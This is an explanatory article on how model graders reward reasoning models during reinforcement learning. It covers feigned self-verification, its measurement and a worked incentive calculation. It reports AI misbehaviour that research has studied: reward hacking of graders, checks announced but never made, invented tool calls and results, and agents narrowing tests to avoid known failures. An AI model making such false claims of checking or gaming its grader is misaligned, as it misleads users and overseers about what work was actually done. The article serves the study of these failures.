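# Feigned verification in reasoning models trained with model graders

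## How does a model grader reward a reasoning model?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, produces responses, and a grader gives each one a numerical reward. An algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely. When the reward depends on whether an answer passes a check, usually against a known answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

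As a normal part of reasoning, a model can check its answer in its chain of thought, for example by putting a solution back into the equation. It can also write that it has done so when it has not. This false statement is called a feigned check. A bare assertion of correctness claims that the answer is right without describing a check. Padding is material that raises a response's grade without bearing on the answer. Whether training rewards any of these depends on how the grader works and how much of the response it receives. In a growing share of training, the grader is a language model, called a model grader.

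### One training step

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study of graders for mathematics, includes a trigonometry problem that can serve as an example here. Two acute angles α and β satisfy sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10, and the problem asks for β. The reference answer is π/4.

The policy receives the problem and generates a group of responses. Generation involves chance, so some responses end in π/4, some in 45°, and others in a wrong angle. The grader gives each one a reward, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's account of an openly released reasoning model, reports that each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, a batch of 512 graded responses. To speed up training, the policy generated 8,192 responses in one round, and the developers split them into 16 batches of 512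 for the updates.

The usual algorithm for the update is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second network of roughly the policy's size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the group. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

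$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A response with a reward above the group's mean has a positive advantage, and the update makes its text more likely. A response below the mean has a negative advantage and becomes less likely. Two devices keep the change small: the algorithm caps how much the altered probabilities can count in one update, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

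Under this formula, only differences in reward within the group affect what the policy learns. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, points out that if all sixteen responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. A feigned check that raises one response's grade slightly can therefore have a large effect when the other responses all earn the same reward.

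The algorithm also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage. Suppose a response reaches π/4 by sound algebra and then mentions a substitution that the policy never carried out. The answer is right and the advantage is positive, so the update reinforces the false sentence along with the algebra. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a reward model scores each reasoning step separately. This requires a grader that can distinguish good steps from steps that only look good.

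Finally, the update has no access to the truth except through the reward. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, mistakes included. ("Verifier" is the common word for a grader that decides whether an answer is correct.)

### From rules to model graders

The simplest grader is a rule-based verifier, a program that compares the final answer with the reference by fixed rules. In the typical setup that *DeepSeek-R1* describes, the policy must put its final answer to a math problem in a specified place, such as a box, so that a program can find it. For programming problems, the grader uses a compiler and test cases instead of a reference answer. The policy earns a further reward for enclosing its reasoning in the prescribed tags, but none of these rewards depend on the content of the reasoning.

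Rules take little compute and seldom accept a wrong answer, but they can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. In the trigonometry problem, Huang and colleagues found that the rules rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4. The rules also rejected an answer that wrote the number of ways to choose four things from n as a fraction, where the reference used the combinatorial symbol. If others in the group write π/4 and receive the reward, the 45° response scores below the group's mean, and the update pushes the policy away from a correct solution. Researchers can add rules for degrees, hours and minutes, or equivalent fractions, but there are always more forms to cover. On average, the rules in this study rejected about one correct answer in seven.

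A model grader can handle the variation because it can work out whether two expressions agree. In the simplest version of the study's grading prompt, the model received the reference answer and the policy's answer, with an instruction to return 1 if they were mathematically equivalent and 0 if they were not or if the answer was nonsense. Model graders differ in how they reach the verdict:

- A generative verifier writes text, often reasoning, before it decides. Given 45° and π/4, one such grader multiplied 45 by π/180, obtained π/4 and returned 1.
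- A discriminative verifier, such as the xVerify models in the same study, outputs the verdict directly. Given the same pair, it would return "correct" or "incorrect" with no conversion on the page.

The text a generative verifier writes before its verdict influences that verdict, so the policy's wording can also affect the reward by changing that text.

Huang and colleagues also combined rules with a model grader in a hybrid verifier. The rules grade every answer first, and the model re-examines only the answers that the rules reject. If the reference answer is π/4, for example, the rules reject 45° and the model then accepts it. This recovers many correct answers with moderate extra computation. But a nonsense answer that fails the rules also goes to the model. The hybrid accepts every wrong answer that the rules accept, plus those that the model accepts on re-examination, so a policy that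 can fool the model can still collect the reward.

Other tasks have no reference answer to compare with. Two good replies to a medical question, for example, may have hardly a sentence in common. For such tasks, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives the grader a rubric, a weighted list of criteria written for the particular prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which a language model answers yes or no for each criterion, and the weighted answers are combined into the reward. Desirable properties have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. A rubric for a question about a sudden, severe headache might give five points for advising urgent care and two for plain language, and subtract four for recommending a prescription drug. A reply that advises urgent care in plain language and doesn't recommend a prescription drug would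 score seven points.

Some criteria are nearly as clear-cut as a reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program to grade criteria with a definite target, such as an option letter or a particular time, and uses a language model only for those that require understanding, such as whether a response expresses the reference's meaning in different words. *Rubrics as Rewards* also tests giving the judge all the criteria at once and having it return a single overall score. Researchers then don't have to tune weights, but they can less easily see which criterion earned the reward. A rubric can also include a criterion like "the response verifies its result", in which case the language of checking counts directly towards the reward.

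*DeepSeek-R1* uses rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic. Its developers avoided neural reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training. They still used learned reward models for general requests, which rules could not assess. They limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement-learning stage because they had found that training with them for longer could lead to the same kind of exploitation.

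### Errors, reward hacking and the reference grade

A grader can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a correct one (a false negative). The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. Recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse, but a grader with a low false-positive rate can still give many of its rewards to wrong answers. Suppose a policy gives 1,000 answers to hard problems and only 100 are correct. A grader that accepts 90 of the correct answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Its precision is 90 out of 135, or about 67 per cent, so a third of the rewards go to wrong answers. On easier problems, where more of the answers are correct,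 the same false-positive rate would give wrong answers a much smaller share of the rewards.

Whether a grader has made an error depends on what its designer wanted to reward. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the aim is valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive. By that standard, a grader that checks only final answers produces a false positive whenever a model guesses correctly and claims a check it never did, even if the grader judges every answer correctly.

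The pattern of the grader's errors also matters. Accepting wrong answers at random adds noise that the policy cannot learn to produce, but if the grader accepts wrong answers because they contain a certain phrase, the policy can learn to use that phrase. Gupta and Joshi call such a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward through a flaw in the grader without doing the task better. The term does not imply intention. A response that happens to contain the trigger earns more reward than others in its group, so the update makes it more likely, and later groups contain more responses with the trigger.

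The training reward rises whether the policy improves or exploits a flaw in the grader, so researchers compare it with a reference grade, which comes from a more trusted grader or an exact program and is not used to update the policy. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, as the reference grader. At successive checkpoints, which are saved states of the policy, they had the policy answer 1,000 problems drawn from the training set and compared GPT-4o's grades with the training reward. A difference that grows during training is the sign of reward hacking, whereas a steady difference may only mean that one grader is stricter.

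A reference grade is only as reliable as its source. Two human annotators graded 1,000 responses for the study, and GPT-4o's grades closely matched theirs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But those responses were ordinary answers to questions from standard datasets, and a policy trained for hundreds of steps against a grader may produce responses unlike any in that test. Rubric grading doesn't even have a known answer to check against. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses the majority vote of a panel of models as its reference, which reduces dependence on any one judge but doesn't correct errors that the judges share.

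### What the grader receives

A grader can respond only to text that reaches it, and developers choose which text that is.

In much mathematical training, the grader receives only the answer extracted from the response. Huang and colleagues gave their untrained model graders the reference answer and the extracted answer, and gave the graders trained for the task the question as well. Neither kind received the policy's working. In this setup, a feigned check in the chain of thought has no effect on the grade. Training can still reinforce the check by accident when it appears in a response with a correct answer, but the response would have received the same grade without it.

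The policy does, however, control the answer field. Instead of an angle, it can write a sentence there that asserts the answer is correct or briefly explains why. A rule-based verifier will normally reject such an answer because it does not match the reference answer, but a model grader has to read it. The policy can therefore make bare assertions and brief claims of checking even in this narrow setting, provided that they fit in the field.

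When a grader scores final answers, real checks can increase a model's reward by catching mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained only with rule-based rewards, came to write longer reasoning with more verification and reflection, and that its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly at one point. The training did not reward such words directly. The checks plausibly spread because they led to more correct answers, and the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition did rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. But a count of "wait" cannot show how many of the checks helped.

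A grader of open-ended replies usually needs the whole visible response, which is everything the user would read. *DeepSeek-R1* used this arrangement for helpfulness. Its reward model scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning before it. This arrangement makes every kind of feigned verification possible. For example, a solution to the trigonometry problem might end with "substituting 45° back confirms the second equation". The grader can confirm the answer by doing the substitution itself: α is about 26.6°, α − β is about −18.4°, and the sine of that angle is about −0.316, which equals −√10/10. But it cannot check whether the policy ever made the substitution, because it did not receive the reasoning. A visible response can also contain padding. DeepSeek guarded against one form of it by matching the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses in the reward model's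 training data, so that the model would not simply learn to favour the longer one.

Giving the grader the chain of thought as well closes part of this gap. *DeepSeek-R1* did so for safety, where harmful content might appear in the reasoning itself. A grader with the full text can look for the substitution that the final answer mentions, and if the reasoning contains none, the claim is false. The policy can still feign the check inside the reasoning, for example by writing "let me verify this" and then repeating the result. A claim to have run a program is harder to check, since the grader would also need a record of what the computer did.

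Developers often withhold the chain of thought from the reward so that it remains useful as evidence of how the model reached its answer. If it affects the grade, training can shape it to score well. Developers can also expose it to the grader by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A grader may therefore receive chains of thought that the developer's stated policy excludes.

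## What makes a check feigned?

In a real check, the result depends on whether the answer is right, and the model's final answer depends on that result. For example, when a model puts a solution back into an equation, a wrong solution normally makes the two sides differ, and the mismatch leads the model to redo its working. A model can write a phrase like "let me verify" without meeting either condition.

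### Five ways to follow a wrong answer

Suppose a model has to solve 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5. It expands the left side as 3x − 2, without multiplying the 2 by 3, and gets x = 7. The correct expansion is 3x − 6, which gives x = 11. The table shows five ways the response might continue from the wrong answer.

| Behaviour | What the response adds after x = 7 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Real check | "With x = 7, the left side is 3(7 − 2) = 15 and the right side is 2·7 + 5 = 19. These differ, so the expansion needs another look." | 11 |
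| Check announced and never made | "Let me verify by substituting 7 into the original equation. Both sides agree." | 7 |
| Decorative check | "With x = 7, the left side is 3(7 − 2) = 15 and the right side is 2·7 + 5 = 19. So x = 7." | 7 |
| Bare assertion of correctness | "This answer is correct." | 7 |
| Padding | "Each side of a linear equation can be drawn as a straight line, and the solution lies where the lines cross." | 7 |

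Only the announced check is feigned in the strict sense. The agreement it reports is false, but if the model had found 11 at the start, the same two sentences would have been correct about the equation and still misreported what the model did.

The term "decorative" comes from *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which uses it for reasoning steps that have almost no causal effect on a model's answer. In the table, the model plainly ignored its check, since 15 does not equal 19. More often, the numbers in a decorative check agree with the answer, and the text looks exactly like a real check. Such a check need not contain a false statement, because the model did do the substitution, but it misleads a reader who takes it as a reason to trust the answer.

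A bare assertion gives the grader nothing to test. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, make a similar distinction with a model judging a Python function. If the model answers that the function is buggy and supplies an input on which it fails, a program can run that input, but no test can confirm an answer that the function is correct. They call testable evidence, such as the failing input, a certificate. For the equation, a certificate would be the two sides worked out at x = 11, both equal to 27.

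Whether text is padding depends on the grader as much as on the text itself. A student might welcome the remark about straight lines, but it is padding if the task asked only for x and the remark raised the grade. To find out whether it did, a researcher has to grade the response with and without the remark. For some kinds of explanation, an exact program can also show whether the added text improved the content.

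### Honest mistakes and intent

A model can also carry out a real check badly. It might substitute 7 into the original equation and miscalculate the left side as 19. Or it might substitute 7 into its own faulty line, 3x − 2 = 2x + 5, where both sides do equal 19. The second check would catch an error in the later algebra but not in the expansion. In both cases the model did the work it reported, so the check is mistaken, not feigned.

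Mistakes of this kind are common among coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs over many steps. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 failed submissions in finite element analysis, a numerical method for calculating, for example, how a structure deforms under load. Often the agents' own tests left out relevant shapes or loads, or the agents took general consistency checks as proof that the numbers were right. One agent's tests passed although its program failed all six of the benchmark's checks. In 15 cases, the agent changed its program after testing it and submitted the new version untested. If such an agent reports that its tests passed, the report is true only of the earlier version.

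*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) also finds that ten agents working through a computer's command line tried to verify 99.5 per cent of their complete solutions. When a check reported an error, the error was real about 93 per cent of the time, but many wrong solutions passed their checks. A wrong answer that the model claims to have checked is therefore weak evidence that the check was feigned.

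A check can be feigned without any aim to deceive, since GRPO reinforces whatever text appears in high-reward responses. A model could also learn to feign checks by imitation, because people who write out solutions often do a check on scrap paper and mention only that it worked. A model trained on their text could learn to report a check without doing one.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether a chain of thought is wrong. In 65 per cent of the wrong ones, the model expressed high confidence while the probe indicated an error. Shifting the activations away from the error signal raised accuracy by 4 per cent at most. A probe can evidently extract information that the model does not use to correct itself, so the mismatch is not necessarily concealment.

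Bottman and Oblomkov found something closer to the everyday idea of a bluff. They trained models with a reward that favored one verdict without checking it. On a logic task where training had made the honest verdict rare, they could still recover the truth from the activations with a probe they had fitted beforehand, so the training had changed the model's output without erasing the information. This does not show that the model planned to mislead, but researchers can find out whether a check took place without settling that question.

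### Is the check on the page or in a log?

The simplest test is to look for the working, which for the equation means both sides with a number in place of x. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to apply a similar rule to long chains of thought. GPT-5 first marked steps where the model explicitly monitored, evaluated or revised its own reasoning. It then separated "rechecks", which test an existing result by recomputing it or trying cases, from "rethinks", which change the strategy. GPT-5 also received the surrounding steps, because a sentence that announces a check does not show whether one follows.

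*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tests whether people and six vision-language models can detect flaws planted in some chains of reasoning about images. Omissions were harder to detect than contradictions or fabrications. With a generic prompt, the models detected 31 per cent of omissions. A prompt that listed the types of error raised this to 79 per cent. With either prompt, the models wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the sound chains. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90 per cent, but the models then flagged half of the sound chains. A grader told to look for missing substitutions may therefore find more of them but also penalise more responses that include the substitution.

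The model may also have done the check in a chain of thought that the grader does not receive. A researcher who has only the visible response can fairly call a claim that the solution checks out "unsupported", but would need to see the chain of thought to call it false.

A model's claim to have used a tool can be checked against a log of what the computer did. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses the term "phantom invocation" for cases where an agent claims to have called a tool or run a command and invents the result, but the log has no record of the action. It distinguishes this from two related behaviours. In fabricated output, a call failed and the agent knowingly presented it as successful. In selective verification, the agent acknowledged that the full set of tests had failed, then narrowed its checks to avoid the known failures.

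Whether a check counts as feigned also depends on how the claim is worded. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes an audit of responses that mentioned running a computation. The auditors counted a response as fabricated if it stated as fact that a run had been completed when it had not, and as honest if it hedged, stated an intention or worked the result out by hand. Without a real run, "I ran this and got 11" was therefore a fabrication, but "I will run this" was not. A search for telltale phrases flagged 26 responses, and two experts confirmed ten fabrications. Ten is a lower bound because the search could miss claims worded differently and excluded the reasoning traces.

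A log can also show that the model never used a tool it had. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports 33 unsupported final claims in 512 first responses from a Qwen model with a tool, and none from a Gemma model. Such a claim is a bare assertion unless the response also says that the tool ran. The counts come from an artificial schedule of tasks, so they do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

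Logs can also be wrong. *Hearsay* (2026) audits the records that agent software writes about its own runs and finds that 33 out of 395 could mislead a reader, mostly because the software had left out tool calls. A reader could then accuse a model of inventing a call that it had made. In another experiment, the researchers inserted a program that reported a failed test as passed, both to the model and to the log. A model that repeats this result is mistaken but honest. Recording the exit code, a number with which a program signals success or failure, outside the agent software exposed all 11 false reports and raised no false alarms in 14 control runs.

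### Does the check hold when someone redoes it?

A grader can repeat a check if the working is written out. Substituting x = 7 gives 15 on one side of the equation and 19 on the other, which disproves the claim that the sides are equal. The grader has to use the original equation, because 7 satisfies the model's faulty expansion.

Redoing a model's check tests the answer and the arithmetic, but doesn't show whether the model actually did the check. A substitution the model made up will pass if the answer is right, and a real one will fail if it contains a mistake. To learn whether the checking affects the answer, researchers have to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

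### What happens after a planted error?

One way to interfere is to plant a mistake before the check. A researcher could take a correct solution of the equation, change 11 to 7 just before "let me verify", and let the model continue. Substituting 7 gives 15 on one side and 19 on the other, so if the model writes that both sides agree, the check was feigned.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, ran a version of this experiment. They placed errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four open models, then checked both the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer against the correct answer. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and the harder MATH500. Qwen3-4B recovered within its written reasoning in 42.7 per cent of the GSM8K cases and 81.9 per cent of the MATH500 cases. Three smaller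 versions of DeepSeek-R1 rarely did, with explicit corrections in under 6 per cent of their GSM8K cases.

In 55 to 78 per cent of the GSM8K cases, the DeepSeek models gave the correct final answer but left the planted error uncorrected in their reasoning, which suggests that they did some checking that the reasoning didn't show. In one example, the reasoning concluded with $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. The effect persisted on new, unpublished problems, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question, which makes it unlikely that the models were solving each problem afresh.

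A model may detect an error without writing down a check. If its answer says "I verified this", the lack of a written check leaves the claim unsupported but does not prove it false. A correct answer after a planted error also does not show that the written checks contributed to it.

Planted errors also differ from the errors a model makes itself. When the reasoning was unaltered, models reached a wrong conclusion and then gave the right answer in at most 1.9 per cent of responses. For the model with the highest rate, this was about one in nine of the cases in which its reasoning had gone wrong. A model may fail to notice its own mistake because it lacks the knowledge that would have prevented it, whereas it can easily compute that a planted slip like 3 + 4 = 6 is wrong.

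### Does the answer depend on the check?

Zhao and colleagues intervened on the steps themselves, including steps of self-verification. They changed the numbers in a step by between 1 and 3, then added the words "The final result is" and measured the probability that the model would give its original answer. They did this with the earlier reasoning intact and again with the numbers in the earlier reasoning altered. If y* is the original answer, the two effects of a step are

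$$N = P(y^* \mid \text{context intact, step intact}) - P(y^* \mid \text{context intact, step altered})$$

$$S = P(y^* \mid \text{context altered, step intact}) - P(y^* \mid \text{context altered, step altered})$$

N measures whether the answer depends on the step when the rest of the reasoning is intact. S measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the rest is damaged. The True-Thinking Score is the average of their absolute values, ½(|N| + |S|).

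Suppose the model has correctly reached 11 and checked it by substitution. Altering the check lowers the probability of 11 only from 0.99 to 0.98, so N is 0.01. When the earlier working is altered, the probability is 0.40 with the check intact and 0.10 with the check altered too, so S is 0.30 and the score is 0.155. The model hardly needed the check when its earlier working was intact, but the check made 11 more likely when that working was altered. If the probability had been 0.10 in both of the latter cases, the score would have been 0.005, and the study counts a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less.

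On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B's reasoning fell at or below that level, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. These figures cover every kind of step, so they don't measure how often the models feigned checks. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, but some were checks. For example, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x, then wrote "Check:" and derived it again. Altering the numbers in that check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion.

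Another experiment used cases in which the written check was correct but the model followed corrupted earlier steps and gave a wrong answer. The researchers adjusted the model's activations on the words of the check, using a direction calculated from the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51 per cent of the cases. In those cases, the written check contained what the model needed, but the model had not been using it.

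A low score has other possible explanations. A model may sensibly disregard an altered check because the new numbers are obviously wrong. A sound check also changes little when the answer is already nearly certain. And forcing an answer prevents the model from generating the reasoning that might identify and resolve a mismatch. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as approximate.

A cruder intervention is to remove the check altogether. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find each candidate answer in the reasoning, and treated everything after the first candidate as reflection. Over 90 per cent of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong answer. The reflections took up between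 16.8 and 47.8 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

To build training data, the same researchers cut the reasoning short at a candidate answer and had the model respond immediately. Its answer differed from the candidate in fewer than 0.5 per cent of cases. However, they had kept only responses that ended with the correct answer and stated it more than six times. The result shows that these models usually give their current candidate answer when interrupted, but it provides little evidence about problems on which a later check might have corrected a wrong answer.

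### Why a confirming check may still be real

Long and colleagues likewise found that about 85 to 95 per cent of rechecks only confirmed an earlier result. A high confirmation rate alone does not make the checks feigned, because most of the intermediate results that models check are presumably right, and a careful check should confirm them. For example, if a model has correctly found x = 11, substituting 11 into the equation should confirm it.

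Cases with a wrong first answer are more informative. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examines how models checked such answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five, and all five corrections concerned formatting. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Those checks were of little use, but we can't tell from the counts whether the models checked badly or didn't check at all.

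There is also evidence that signs of doubt in the text often correspond to real uncertainty. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) used probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each point in the reasoning. On questions that mostly required recall, the probes could often identify the answer long before the text revealed it. The paper calls the reasoning after that point "performative". On graduate-level science questions, the answer tended to appear in the probes' predictions and in the text at about the same time.

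Boppana and colleagues then counted the steps at which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation on the recall questions. Such steps made up 2.0 per cent of all steps in responses where the probe was at least 90 per cent confident throughout, and 4.5 per cent in the others. They conclude that these moments are mostly genuine. The difference partly supports this, but the model still produced such steps at nearly half the rate of the other responses when its answer was settled. The steps also did not reliably occur close to a shift in the probe's confidence, and the pattern varied between models and sets of questions.

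Unproductive checking also occurs without a model grader, for example in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained only with rule-based rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) compares that model's responses to the same questions with and without reflection. In nearly half of the comparisons, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that a grader that scores only outcomes cannot distinguish fabricated from faithful reasoning.

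When a policy trained with a model grader writes many confirming checks, the grader may not be the cause. To show that it is, researchers would need a comparison run that differs only in the grader, or evidence that checking language raises the grade of an otherwise identical response.

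## Why can training favour the words of a check over the check?

If a grader accepts more wrong answers when they come with a claim of checking, making that claim raises the policy's expected reward even when the policy never made the check. The short calculation that follows shows by how much, using illustrative numbers rather than experimental results.

### What the words and the check each earn

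Suppose a policy answers 40 per cent of problems correctly, so its accuracy p is 0.4. The grader accepts 95 per cent of correct answers (t = 0.95), whether or not they mention a check. It accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers that make no such claim (f₀ = 0.05) and 30 per cent of wrong answers that do (f₁ = 0.30). An accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, so the expected reward equals the chance of acceptance:

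$$R_{\text{plain}} = pt + (1-p)f_0 = 0.38 + 0.03 = 0.41$$

$$R_{\text{claim}} = pt + (1-p)f_1 = 0.38 + 0.18 = 0.56$$

The claim changes none of the answers, yet it raises the reward by (1 − p)(f₁ − f₀) = 0.15.

If the policy makes a real check and reports it, and the check catches enough mistakes to raise its accuracy to 0.55, the expected reward becomes 0.6575. This is 0.0975 more than the expected reward with the words alone. The increase is the gain in accuracy multiplied by the difference between t and f₁, or 0.15 × 0.65.

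| Response | Accuracy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| No check and no claim | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Feigned check | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Real check, not mentioned | 0.55 | 0.545 |
| Real check, reported | 0.55 | 0.6575 |

A policy that makes a real check and reports it gets the most reward. But claiming to have checked adds more reward than checking does, so a policy that checks silently gets slightly less than one that only pretends to check. The check would have to raise accuracy by about 23 percentage points to add as much as the claim.

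The check also adds less as the grader gives more credit to the words. If the claim made no difference to the grader, and f₁ was 0.05, the same check would add 0.135. With f₁ at 0.60, it would add only 0.0525, while the words would add 0.33. If f₁ reached 0.95, the grader would accept right and wrong answers equally often when they came with the claim, and the check would add nothing.

The value of the claim also depends on how hard the problem is, because in this example the claim helps only wrong answers. It is worth 0.225 when the policy solves one problem in ten and 0.025 when it solves nine in ten. The incentive to make the claim is therefore strongest on hard problems, where a real check would be most useful.

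With a rule-based verifier that reads only the final answer, f₁ equals f₀ and the words earn nothing.

A claim to have checked is also easier to sample than a useful check. The claim takes one sentence, whereas a useful check requires the policy to do the working, notice a mismatch, find the mistake and correct it. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the policy already produces. If one response in ten contains a claim and one in a hundred contains a useful check, a group of eight responses has a 57 per cent chance of including at least one claim and an 8 per cent chance of including at least one useful check.

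### A problem that no response solves

Because GRPO compares responses within a group, it can turn this difference in acceptance into a strong push. Suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong, and the grader accepts two of them because they claim a check. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the advantages are

$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0-0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

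The update makes the two feigned checks more likely and the six plain answers less likely. It also reinforces the rest of the text in the two accepted responses, but that text varies from problem to problem, while the claim to have checked recurs. A single group might reward a plain wrong answer by chance, but over many groups the grader in this example accepts wrong answers six times as often when they include the claim. The policy can consistently learn only to make the claim from such problems, because the group contains no correct answer to reinforce.

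Under an exact verifier, all eight rewards would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. Gupta and Joshi note that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every response earns the same reward. With the credulous grader the rewards differ, so DAPO would keep this group.

If one of the other six responses had been correct, and the grader had accepted it along with the two feigned checks, each of the three accepted responses would have had an advantage of about +1.29. With an exact verifier, the correct response would have had an advantage of +2.65 and every other response −0.38. The false acceptances would therefore have roughly halved the reinforcement of the correct response and reinforced each feigned check just as strongly.

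### Random errors mostly slow learning

Much of the theory of imperfect verifiers assumes random errors, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what GRPO does in that case. If b is the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, its rate of change in their simplest model is

$$\dot b = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2, \qquad J = t - f$$

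where η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the reward and f is the false-positive rate. The quantity J, called Youden's index, measures how much more often the verifier accepts correct answers than wrong ones. When J is positive, wrong answers die out. When it is zero the policy drifts, and when it is negative wrong answers take over. A smaller positive J slows learning but leads to the same end.

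The result assumes very small updates, an average over unlimited samples, no penalty for departing from the starting model, and a policy that already solves the problem occasionally.

The same researchers tested the prediction on Python programming tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba. They flipped the outcomes of the unit tests at random and trained for 1,410 steps, with five runs for each setting. The model's accuracy started at about 12.8 per cent and rose to 20.8 per cent with clean rewards. It reached 13.4 per cent at J = 0 and fell to 0.16 per cent at J = −0.1. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0 per cent with a verifier that rejected 70 per cent of correct programs and 14.6 per cent with one that accepted 70 per cent of wrong programs. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment supports the predicted direction but cannot confirm that they would have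 caught up.

Other results fit the theory less well. In studies that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40 per cent of questions were flipped, against 75.9 per cent without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Random rewards improved one Qwen model by 21.4 points. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark before.

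Researchers can also correct for random errors when they know the error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) added 10 per cent false positives and 20 per cent false negatives, then adjusted the training update for those rates. On average, the corrected runs stayed close to runs trained with clean rewards.

In the worked example, J is 0.90 for plain answers and 0.65 for answers with a claim, so the theory predicts learning in both cases. It does not cover the choice between them because it assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance, whereas a policy that can add the claim can raise that chance from 5 to 30 per cent. If f₁ were as high as t, J would fall to zero once every response contained the claim, and the policy would stop improving.

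### Errors that depend on the wording

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such weaknesses into an exact verifier. Their policies added and subtracted decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Some verifiers made random errors, some accepted every answer within 10 per cent of the right one, and some accepted every response that contained a chosen word. The table gives the accuracy of two policies on 500 new problems.

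| Error built into the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered accuracy by a few points, while accepting any answer that contained a particular word lowered it by between 21 and 92 points. When the word was "Certainly", the policies put it at the start of mostly correct solutions. Their accuracy rose and then levelled off because nearly every response already earned the full reward.

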